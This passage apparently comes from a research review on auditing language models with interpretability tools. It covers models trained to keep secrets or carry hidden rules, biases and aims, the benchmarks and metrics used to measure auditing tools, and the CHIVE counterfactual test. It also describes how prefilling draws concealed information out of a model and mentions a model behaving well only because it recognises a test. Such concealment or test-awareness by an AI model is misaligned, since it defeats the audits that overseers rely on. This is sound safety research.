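| Tokens most similar to the activation | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| SAE descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Prefilling | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| User sampling | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The black-box methods clearly outperformed the white-box tools on two of the three secrets. Prefilling with words such as "My secret is" hardly worked for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word in English. Asking for it in another language worked notably better. The white-box tools also failed on the secret word, but for a different reason. A model can refuse a direct request without representing the word internally, so the activation may not contain it.

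White-box tools did much better on the secret word when someone asked the model for a hint. The auditor's success rose from 42% to 84% with the logit lens. When Cywiński and colleagues took the same readout from ordinary Gemma, success fell to 19%, so the useful signal came from the secret-keeping model. However, they did not test the black-box methods on these exchanges, and a stronger auditor might have solved more of the hints unaided. An earlier draft of the paper also reported better white-box results on the secret word, but the model in that draft had been trained without ordinary conversations, which left its activations unusually full of the secret.

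Karvonen and colleagues later tried their activation oracle on the same kinds of model. It scored 21% on the secret word, well ahead of every method in the table, but only 59% on the encoded instruction, where prompting came close to 100%. *Pando*'s confounder therefore applies strongly to the encoded instruction and much less to the secret word. White-box tools may also not need training to get similar results. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes one without training that came close to the oracle on secret words and did better on gender.

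Tools that describe activations in words raise a related problem, because a description may come from the text the target read or from the describing model's own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested two such tools on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A model given only the text matched the better tool on Llama and outperformed both on Ministral.

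They then taught a target model the tastes of invented people, and neither tool could report any of them from the target's activations. When they taught these facts only to the describing model, the tools answered correctly about a quarter to a third of the time, even though the target had never learned them. The activation oracle's result on the secret word is better evidence that it reads information from activations, because the word was not in the text and the oracle had trained only on ordinary Gemma.

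Models outside Pando also differ in how much they reveal, even without being trained to explain or conceal anything. Wang and colleagues planted biases in medical models, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, by training them only on the final answers. An auditing agent then questioned each model, with or without a white-box tool. Its success with questions alone correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made it worse at finding an age bias.

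### Comparing two models by their answers

An auditor who does not know what to ask can start by comparing a new model with an older version, which is called model diffing. Researchers often do this using the models' internals, but Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods that need only the models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts.

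In one method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, groups similar differences and summarises each group. The other method feeds the answers to a separate model with an SAE and looks for latents that fire more often on one audited model's answers. This second method is still black-box for the audited models, because it uses only their text.

Both methods produce hypotheses such as "the new model uses more tables". Kempf and colleagues checked these on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts where the behaviour distinguishes the two answers, and its accuracy is the share of those where it names the right model. Earlier work had combined the two into one score:

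score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.10, the same as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Reporting separately how often a hypothesis applies and how often it is right avoids confusing a rare but reliable difference with a vague one.

The SAE method and the plain language-model method had similar accuracy and frequency. On a model trained to give risky financial advice, both detected that the advice was harmful, but only the plain language-model method detected that the model's answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496. The SAE method tended to describe details. Between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, it found more pipe characters and hyphens where the other method found more tables. The SAE therefore gave no general advantage over a language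 model given the same answers.

Neither method found the hidden assumption in one of Cywiński and colleagues' gender models, though both found side effects of its training, such as shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues later checked the answers and found that the assumption never showed in them, so no method restricted to those answers could have found it. They think access to the model's internals might have helped. An auditor given SAE descriptions scored 87% on the gender models, which seems to support this, but the auditor was told that the secret was the user's gender and had only two options. Prefilling did better under the same conditions. The diffing methods may have failed for lack of the right question rather than lack of access to activations.

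### From small rules to hidden aims

Zhong and colleagues regard Pando as an easy case. They argue that tools that struggle with a rule about four labelled fields in a small model are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. They assume that rules and hidden aims differ only in difficulty, but the two may also suit different tools.

A rule about used cars under $30,000 is arbitrary, so an SAE trained on general text is unlikely to learn a latent for it. By contrast, people write about pleasing a reward model, and that aim can affect answers on many subjects. Natural language autoencoders helped in the earlier auditing game by naming the aim. Gradients would probably do worse in that game than in Pando. They could show which words in a request led a model to add chocolate to a recipe, but those words don't state the model's aim. Pando's ranking of tools may therefore not hold for hidden aims.

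The design is easier to apply elsewhere than the ranking. Researchers could plant the same aim in models that admit it, say nothing about it or give a false reason, and check whether a tool's advantage over prompting grows as the models' own explanations get worse. AuditBench comes close to this, because some of its models admit their planted behaviour more readily than others. White-box tools improved results on the easiest models and worsened them on the hardest, the opposite of what one would expect if the tools revealed what a model conceals. However, the researchers had also planted the behaviour differently in the hardest models, so concealment may not be the reason.

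Planted behaviour of any size may also be a poor guide to how well a tool works. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that a tool's success depends strongly on the training method used to plant the behaviour. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives Pando's negative results some support, reporting that three activation-based tools were no better than transcripts alone at predicting behaviour that nobody had planted.

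## How the planting of a behaviour changes the score

Training a flaw into a model also changes the model in other ways, and an auditing tool may succeed by detecting those changes. The tool could then score well on a benchmark of planted behaviours but fail on a model that acquired the same flaw by accident.

### Ways to plant a behaviour

To plant a behaviour, developers usually train a finished chat model further on a small set of examples that all concern that behaviour. Researchers call this narrow fine-tuning. One behaviour that Szablewski and colleagues planted was mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters.

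AuditBench uses two common methods to plant a behaviour, training on demonstrations and training on synthetic documents. The demonstrations here are answers to military questions that mention submarines, and a model trained on them also learns whatever else the answers have in common, such as their style. Synthetic documents, such as invented news articles or CVs, are written as if the behaviour were an established fact, and researchers often use them to plant false beliefs.

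Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same question and trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If the two answers differ only in whether they mention submarines, the effects of their shared style should largely cancel out, so the model is less likely to change in other ways.

In distillation, the developer plants the behaviour in one model, the teacher, and has it answer questions. A fresh model, the student, then trains on those answers. This is also training on demonstrations, but the answers come from a model that already has the behaviour rather than from a writer told to insert it.

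### Traces of narrow training

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations even on text unrelated to the planted subject. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original over the same 10,000 passages of web text. At the middle layer, they calculated the average difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens:

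δⱼ = average of (hⱼ, fine-tuned − hⱼ, original)

Here hⱼ is the activation at token j. They decoded these differences into words with the logit lens and a related method, and also steered the fine-tuned model with the differences. When they steered a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

The tests covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An investigator agent, GPT-5, received the decoded words and the steered answers, and could send five prompts to the models. It identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no activation differences. It recovered details less often, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, and for 1% without the differences.

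Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. Since every training example concerns the same subject, a model can predict the examples better by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the same part from the original model. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the constant signal came from overfitting. In the third, Gemma, replacing almost any part of the activation did some damage, so the result was unclear.

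Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. A tool that relies on a constant signal may therefore do well on narrowly trained models but miss a flaw that arose during broad training.

The obvious remedy is to broaden the training data. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about the planted facts and added up to 80,000 unrelated ones. Adding one unrelated document for every ten relevant ones weakened the traces substantially. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5. The unrelated documents also made the false facts harder to plant, especially in Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers still recommended mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour.

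### The same behaviour planted in different ways

If the training method affects how easily a tool finds a behaviour, researchers need to separate this effect from differences in how often the models show the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues did so with three harmless behaviours. One set of models states eight false facts about baking cakes, including that the oven should be set to 450°F. Another favours Italian food, and the third brings up submarines.

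They planted each behaviour in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using seven training methods. Six fine-tune a finished model on demonstrations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, is meant to resemble how a flaw might arise in practice. It repeats OLMo's original preference training, on about 378,000 pairs, after changing or adding a small share of them to favour the behaviour. Including repeat runs and a second set of submarine models, this produced 61 models.

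The researchers adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. In the OLMo models, the rates were roughly 23–31% for cakes, 9–15% for Italian food and 75–81% for submarines, compared with 3%, 3% and 21% in the unmodified model. On unrelated prompts, the trained models showed the behaviour 0.14% of the time on average. The researchers also had a language model guess each behaviour from ordinary answers to unrelated prompts. It did moderately well on the submarine models trained on documents, so they left those models out of the main comparison.

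They then tried four ways of reading the models, mostly by comparing each model's activations with those of the model it came from. Two were an activation oracle and steering with the activation difference. In both, a language model that did not know the behaviour had to guess it from the output. The other two were the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers. For these, a judge who knew the behaviour picked out the relevant words.

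The largest difference came from distillation. Activation oracles led to correct identifications 41.1% of the time for the trained models but only 16.3% for students distilled from them. The 16.3% excludes those of the 96 students whose teachers had only been instructed to show the behaviour. Accuracy was 28.9% for students whose teachers had learned from demonstrations, 21.7% for documents, and 5.6% for preference pairs. Accuracy was 10.8% on integrated DPO models, so distilling from a preference-trained teacher made the behaviour at least as hard to identify, without repeating a whole stage of training.

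Students train on demonstrations too, so demonstrations alone cannot explain why many fine-tuned models are easy to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the examples used in ordinary fine-tuning have an unnatural style that leaves a trace in the model. A student learns the behaviour from its teacher's normal prose, so it may not acquire the same trace. However, every teacher was built on a different model from its student, so the results may not hold when both are versions of the same model.

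No training method made behaviours consistently easy or hard to read. The table shows the percentage of the logit lens's predicted probability that fell on words related to the behaviour in the OLMo models. Each figure is the highest result from three layers.

| Training method | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| DPO, mixed | 0.03 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
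| DPO, unmixed | 0.07 | 0.9 | 20.8 |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 0.01 | 0.10 | 16.2 |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 0.04 | 0.09 | 68.7 |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1 | 0.12 | left out |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4 | 0.04 | left out |

Many of the small figures are probably noise. The researchers estimated the noise level by having the judge for one behaviour grade models trained on another, and the logit lens's scores were often no higher than that level. The differences between the submarine models are much larger. Unmixed demonstrations gave a reading 20 times as high as integrated DPO, although the models mentioned submarines about equally often. In the cake models, documents left the strongest trace and unmixed demonstrations left almost none.

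Changing the base model also changed some of the rankings. For Italian food, activation oracles and steering ranked the training methods similarly in OLMo and Gemma, but for cakes the rankings differed substantially. Submarine models trained on wholly synthetic examples were generally harder to read than those trained on rewritten versions of existing ones. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake models, which were already hard to read.

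Having the original model for comparison often mattered more than the training method. For the submarine model trained on unmixed demonstrations, the logit lens put 68.7% of the probability on relevant words at the last layer when applied to the difference between the trained and original models, but about 0.001% when applied to the trained model alone. A developer auditing its own model may have an earlier version, but that version could already have the flaw.

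### Why the two studies disagree about mixing

Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent benefit from mixing in unrelated data. In eight comparisons between mixed and unmixed OLMo models, mixing substantially lowered the activation oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the earlier finding that even a little unrelated data reliably weakens the traces.

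A difference in design may explain part of the conflict. Minder and colleagues kept the number of relevant documents fixed, so some of their mixed models also held the planted beliefs less firmly. Szablewski's team adjusted the training until mixed and unmixed models showed the behaviour about equally often. Some of the earlier drop in readability may therefore have come from a weaker behaviour. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the traces also faded in models that kept most of the false facts.

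The results also depend on the tool. Minder's team mainly decoded activation differences into words, and the closest match in the later study is the logit lens. When its readings rose above the noise, they were lower in mixed models somewhat more often than they were higher. The two studies conflict most clearly on activation oracles. A benchmark developer cannot assume that mixing in other data has made a model realistic, or even harder to interpret.

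### Damaged models

Models that show a planted behaviour equally often can still differ in how well they do other tasks. In *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note from June 2026, Arcadia Alignment tested several public collections of models with planted behaviours, including some of the AuditBench models. Most models kept their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, but many became worse at following instructions and predicting web text, and less consistent when choosing between outcomes. No model stayed close to its original on every test.

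Some of the damage could give the planted behaviour away. The smaller Qwen versions of the AuditBench models often brought up PRISM-4, the fictional assistant in their training documents, when nobody had mentioned it. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% referred to the assistant or its invented developer. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also stated the hidden behaviour as fact. If the sample was representative, about 3% of all completions (0.152 × 0.41 × 0.5) revealed the behaviour without any relevant prompt, so an auditor could come across it without any tool that reads activations.

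So text completion may have done well on AuditBench partly because models repeated their training documents. But AuditBench's main results come from Llama models, and the leakage figures come from Qwen models. One of AuditBench's developers replied to the post that the team had barely used the Qwen models. One of these models had also often stopped producing its written reasoning properly. The developer's explanation was that the Qwen models had been trained without reasoning, using the team's own format.

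Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, because the drops on MMLU were small and a model trained to be poetic or flattering might be expected to follow instructions less exactly. But the commenter agreed that the planted behaviours were too conspicuous for a test of auditing. For a benchmark of auditing tools, how conspicuous the behaviours are matters more than whether the models are good assistants. Arcadia Alignment describes the work as an exploratory project of two to three weeks.

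### When a more natural model is easier to read

Wang and colleagues turned such concerns into a set of measurements, each of which compares a model organism with the model it came from. They check three things:

- **Behaviour:** how often the model shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, and how often it does so when the trigger is absent.
- **General ability:** its scores on MMLU and on a test of chat quality, and its accuracy in the relevant field if the behaviour belongs to one.
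- **Naturalness:** whether a language model can tell its written reasoning from the original's, and whether the activation differences reveal the subject of its training.

For written reasoning, the judge sees solutions to maths problems and decides which model wrote each one. If d is the judge's accuracy, the naturalness score is

2 × (1 − d)

with a maximum of 1. A judge that can only guess is right half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the judge is right 77% of the time, the score is 0.46. Wang's team reviewed 11 earlier projects and found that all had measured the target behaviour but none had fully reported chat quality.

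Wang's team applied these tests to 80 of the Pando models, which had learned hidden car-buying rules from the decisions alone. The original models kept 86% of the base model's chat score, and their written reasoning scored 0.47 for naturalness. The team then planted the same 80 rules with DPO, requiring the same 95% accuracy. The new models averaged about 94% of the base model's chat score and 0.88 for naturalness.

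With the logit lens, rules tended to become easier to recover in the retrained models whose general knowledge and chat quality improved most. If realism made models harder to read, the tools should have done worse on the retrained models. Changes in the four ability and naturalness scores explained 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens's results changed, beyond what the depth of the rule explained. Of the other eight methods, including two baselines, only circuit tracing showed a significant link, and that result depended on a few models.

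One of the rules used a car's brand, number of seats and price, and usually rejected BMWs. In six examples where the model rejected a BMW, brand names appeared among the logit lens's ten highest-ranked words 13 times before retraining and 64 times after. In four of five attempts, a predictor using the original model's readout found only a rule about price, which was right 56% of the time. With the retrained model's readout, four of five attempts found rules involving both brand and price, which were right 74–77% of the time.

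Comparing each model with its own retrained version avoids a misleading correlation. Among the original 80 models, those with better general abilities were also easier to read. But a predictor that saw only ten decisions and had no access to the model also did better on those models. Simpler rules were easier to guess and did less damage when planted. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for the simplicity of the rule, the correlation disappeared.

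Across 19 of the OLMo models with planted quirks, the logit lens's score also correlated with MMLU (rank correlation 0.76) and chat quality (0.61) when the lens was applied to each model alone. Most of this was because preference-trained models had higher lens scores, MMLU scores and chat quality than the rest. There was no clear correlation when the lens was applied to the difference between each model and its original.

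The OLMo evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. For the submarine models, the probability on relevant words ranged only from 0.016% to 0.087%, and Szablewski's team had found that readings of this kind were no higher than noise. The 0.087% came from the integrated DPO model, which was the easiest of the five to read on its own but the hardest to read by comparison with its original.

Their medical models gave mixed results as well. The team measured how many of the words the Jacobian lens produced were relevant to each planted bias. Among models biased by a patient's race, the lens tended to produce more relevant words for those that kept more medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among models biased by gender, it tended to produce fewer for those that kept more chat quality (−0.40). All of these results are correlational, so they do not show that preserving a model's abilities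 makes it easier or harder to interpret.

Arcadia Alignment distinguishes two kinds of realism in model organisms, which helps to reconcile these findings. A model organism can be realistic because its behaviour arose through plausible training, or because it otherwise behaves like a model that a company might release. The evidence that realism makes models harder to read is mostly about the first kind. Integrated DPO models were among the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering, and broad chat training left few traces. Preserving a model's ordinary abilities could instead make it easier to read, because a damaged model may represent brands or ships less clearly, which would make a tool that looks for those words less useful.

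The two goals can also conflict. Minder's team recommended mixing in other data to hide the traces of training, but Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without a specific reason. In all six comparisons on medical models, adding chat data made the written reasoning less natural, partly because the models copied the style of that data. After training on one chat collection, the models used bulleted lists in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

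Their preferred remedy is to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_fine-tuned

The model ranges from the original at q = 0 to fully fine-tuned at q = 1. In one model with an age bias, lowering q to 0.8 kept the planted behaviour about as frequent and restored some of the lost ability. At 0.6 and below, the behaviour became too rare. Lowering q makes the model behave more naturally, but it doesn't make the way the model acquired the bias more realistic.

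### What a benchmark should report

Developers should report how often each model shows its behaviour, with and without the trigger, and match these rates before comparing training methods. AuditBench varies the training method without matching the rates, so score differences between its versions may partly reflect how strongly the models show the behaviour.

Benchmark developers should also report results separately for each training method and base model, because an overall average depends on which models they include. Based on Szablewski's figures, activation oracles would score about 35% on a benchmark with three trained models for every distilled one, and about 22% if the proportions were reversed. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including students of preference-trained teachers because these models are hard to read and take few resources to make.

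To interpret a score, a reader also needs to know how the researchers used the tool, including whether they had the original model for comparison, which layers they read, and what score the same judge gives to models without the behaviour. The last of these mattered in the main SAE test on 12 Gemma models, where only one score exceeded the estimated noise level (0.062 against 0.057). Without that estimate, a reader could have mistaken several of the other scores for weak evidence of the behaviour.

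Reporting models' general ability and naturalness would reveal damaged models, and sampling text on unrelated subjects would reveal models that recite their training documents. These checks are also proxies, and both Wang and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment warn that developers could optimise for them without making the models more realistic.

How realistic a model needs to be depends on its purpose. A commenter on *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case models, which are meant to be at least as hard as any real case, from models built to resemble a real case. A worst-case model need not be realistic, and a tool that fails on it may still work on an ordinary flaw. Success on easy, narrowly trained models is weak evidence that a tool will find real flaws. To support that claim, developers would need either test models that resemble real cases or good reason to think that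 their test models are harder than real cases.

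## Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers can avoid the problems of planted behaviour by studying the odd things that ordinary models already do. But nobody knows for certain why a model does them, so researchers can't grade an explanation against a known answer. They can instead check whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next.

### Counterfactual simulatability

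Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, called this property counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers such questions. Chen and colleagues measured precision, the share of related questions on which the reader's expectation matches the model's answer. It was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, and explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise.

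Precision alone can overstate how much an explanation helps, because the reader might have predicted the answers without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has a predictor answer first without the explanation and then with it, and scores the explanation by the improvement. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two phases with both people and language models as predictors.

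### How CHIVE finds a cause

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues applied this idea to interpretability tools. They needed many unplanned behaviours with tested causes, so they built an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It works in four steps.

CHIVE first samples the target model's answers to ordinary prompts. The test set started from 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The target answered each prompt 30 times.

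Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which a separate model uses to classify every answer. In one case, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so with the inputs 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated this range in 26 of its 30 answers, for example as 2 to 9.

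Next, an Opus agent looks for the cause by editing the prompt, sampling 30 new answers and comparing the error rates. When it renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error rate fell to 3%. With "upper" and "lower" it was 57%, which suggests that names implying limits mislead the model. To test other explanations, the agent showed the function without the surrounding code, which left the error rate at 93%, and added a comment explaining what the parameters do, which lowered it only to 73%.

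Finally, a judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. For the test data, the researchers averaged five such scores and kept investigations with an average of at least 8. Each investigation cost about $1.90. Many of the written explanations probably still leave out part of the cause, so the researchers did not treat them as correct and relied only on the measured effects of the edits.

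### From investigations to a test

Each investigation supplies up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 points, and as false if it moved by at most 15. The researchers left out edits with effects in between. With 30 answers before and after an edit, the standard error of the change can be as large as

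√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.13

or 13 points. A real change of 30 points could therefore easily measure 20 or 40, and a single cut-off at 30 would mislabel many claims. The gap makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the moderate effects that are probably hardest to judge. The false claims are still plausible, because each was a hypothesis that the agent had thought worth testing.

The researchers also removed claims with vague causes, edits whose effects did not reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 of 4,433 claims for Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 of 4,041 for the other target, Qwen3-8B.

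A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and one claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. It uses either the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five calls to one tool. It can ask an activation oracle its own questions about a chosen passage, or select up to 32 tokens per call for an NLA or SAE to describe. The tools therefore had a better chance of helping here than in AuditBench, where the agent could not choose what the tools were applied to.

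### No uplift

The table gives each predictor's AUROC for Gemma-3-27B, where guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA and SAE considerably lowered Gemini's. The tools also didn't help Opus when Qwen3-8B was the target, including when Qwen reasoned in writing before it answered.

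The researchers tried hard to find a setting in which the tools would help. They varied the number of tool calls and tokens per call, but the change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Claude Fable 5 optimised the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, without success. For short conversations, the researchers gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token so that it could not miss the relevant one, but this did not help. Restoring the claims they had filtered out did not change the conclusion.

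Better activation oracles might have helped more. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes current oracles as vague and prone to hallucination, but its improvements to training raised their capabilities only marginally. The CHIVE researchers trained oracles for Qwen3-8B on similar extra data and saw no gain over the published oracle.

With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the 682 true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the 612 false ones. Overall, it fell from about 73.5% to 71.5%. More than 80% of the answers that changed moved towards "this edit will have no effect". A predictor that became more sceptical without learning anything would show the same pattern. AUROC is the better measure here because it does not change if a predictor lowers all its estimates by the same amount.

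### What the tools reported

Knowing that one feature of the prompt causes the behaviour helps predict the effect of an edit. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but a language-model judge found that they explicitly stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). The share was still only 1.2% when the judge read the descriptions of every token, so the predictor's choice of tokens does not explain the low figure.

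Weaker clues were more common. A judge who did not know which claims were true found some support for the proposed link in 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by just 0.001, so they seem to have repeated information the predictor already had from the conversation.

The tools did change some predictions for good reasons. A user had shown Gemma code produced by a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from finished software, and Gemma wrongly described one expression as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. From the transcript, Opus estimated a 0.25 probability that Gemma would make the same mistake if it saw the expression by itself. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but never decompilers, which suggested a memorised association, and Opus correctly raised its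 estimate to 0.72.

In another conversation, Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus concluded that changing the default would not matter. Opus had leaned slightly towards the correct answer before it used the NLA.

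### Does planting make the difference?

All three kinds of tool had helped investigators with planted behaviours. The researchers think this is because narrow fine-tuning leaves content in the activations that does not belong in the conversation. To find the secret word in a Taboo model, for example, an auditor can list the concepts active where the assistant's turn begins and pick out any that do not appear in the text. In CHIVE, by contrast, the cause of a behaviour is part of the prompt, which the predictor can already read.

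The NLA's descriptions fit this account, but the researchers did not test it by comparing planted and natural behaviours on the same task. The tasks also differ because an auditor of a planted model has to discover what is wrong, so a tool can help by suggesting a topic, whereas CHIVE's predictor is given both the behaviour and a possible cause and only has to judge whether they are connected. The researchers justify this by arguing that a frontier model can usually guess roughly the right cause of an odd behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts, so choosing among the guesses is the more important skill.

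Where a behaviour's cause lies seems to matter more to whether these tools help than whether someone planted the behaviour. Pando's decision rules are planted but depend on fields in the prompt, and SAEs gave no reliable benefit there, which suggests that planting alone does not make a behaviour readable. Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answer was a natural behaviour whose cause was probably outside the prompt, and the NLA's descriptions gave a useful clue to it. CHIVE cannot show how often natural behaviours have causes in the prompt, because it searches for causes only by editing prompts.

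A reader of the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, suggested another reason for the result. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its written reasoning cited the show's fame. Moving the show from first to last place cut this to 4 of 30 answers. The reader wondered whether the model had simply learned that most lists start with the best item. Such a habit might involve too little internal processing for any tool to detect.

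### Whether the information is there to read

The activations may not contain the causal link, or they may contain it in a form that current tools miss. CHIVE looked for evidence of the link by training models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. If a model can use private information about itself, it should learn to predict these effects better than another model trained on the same examples. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained to predict itself and the other, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself.

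*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a contrasting result. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B an additional role, the observer, which answers questions about what the assistant has done. The observer shares the assistant's weights and has access to its internal computation. They trained it partly on data made with CHIVE's method, then tested whether it could detect behaviour such as flattery, lying and cheating on programming tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a more capable outside model reading the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle.

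Two larger models trained on the observer's data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that access to the assistant's internals helped the observer. But both did worse than the outside model, which had no such training, so the training may not have suited them, and the comparison probably overstates the benefit of access. When the observer reasoned before answering, it only matched the outside model (0.823 against 0.822). Detecting misbehaviour is also a different task from predicting the effect of an edit. The result makes it more plausible that activation oracles fail to extract some useful information, but it doesn't show that this information includes CHIVE's causal links.

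### What the test leaves out

CHIVE's predictors may read activations but not change them. Steering or activation patching would let the predictor run something close to the experiment whose result it must predict, because an edited activation can imitate an edited prompt. This rule excludes methods better suited to finding causes. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, studied how two models judge moral dilemmas when the user suggests that the author is in the wrong. The suggestion lowered Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6%, but a search of 500 answers found only four that acknowledged it.

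Im and colleagues held each answer fixed, compared the model's word-by-word predictions with and without the suggestion, and trained a small module to reproduce the difference by editing activations. The most important edits were often at the words of the question and at spaces and line breaks. Copying the original model's activations at those places from one version of the prompt to the other confirmed that they carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. The method can show where a known cause acts, but it requires both versions of the prompt, so using it on CHIVE's test would mean supplying the answer in advance.

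CHIVE's result covers three tools that describe activations, so it is weak evidence about gradients or methods that trace a model's circuits. Gradients are an obvious omission because they require no edits and were the only white-box tools that reliably helped in Pando.

Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach without running the edits, because some effects may be unpredictable. If Opus were already close to that limit, no tool could help much. There seems to be a little room for improvement, at least on the claims the researchers filtered out. On the full set of claims, models trained to predict their own behaviour beat Opus's AUROC by 0.015 and 0.033, with most of the gain on claims with vague causes. On the claims that remained after filtering, they only matched it.

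Anyone who can query the model could skip the tools and run the edit. The researchers accept this, and argue that any test with checkable answers will have the same weakness. Sam Marks, one of them, considered theirs a fair test that the tools could plausibly have passed, but not the strongest case for interpretability. He expects the tools to be more useful where behavioural experiments are hardest. For example, a model might refrain from killing someone only because it recognises that it is being tested, and it is very difficult to build a scenario realistic enough to find out.

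Even so, CHIVE tests something close to what investigators need to know. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what the model was thinking or which features of the context drove its decision. CHIVE tests only the second of these. A tool might correctly report that a model regarded breaking a rule as legitimate, but that belief explains the violation only if the model would have obeyed the rule without it. *Would this change your answer?* recommends treating causal claims based on a tool's output as at most suggestive until the tool improves predictions on a test of this kind.

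## Use in pre-release audits and incident investigations

Developers already use interpretability tools to audit models before release and to investigate incidents. In these cases nobody planted the behaviour being investigated, so researchers can trust a tool's suggestion only as far as other evidence supports it.

### Odd behaviour in Claude models

The Russian answer described earlier was one of several language switches in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts, each ending in a different language, and counted how often each language appeared in the NLA's descriptions. The language of the eventual answer appeared well before the answer began, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. The user in the Russian transcript had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne.

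The mistranslated training examples the researchers later found are the best corroboration, because anyone can read them without an NLA. Retraining the model without those examples would directly test whether they caused the switching. The finding gave Anthropic faulty data to fix, but the published account mentions no release decision that depended on it.

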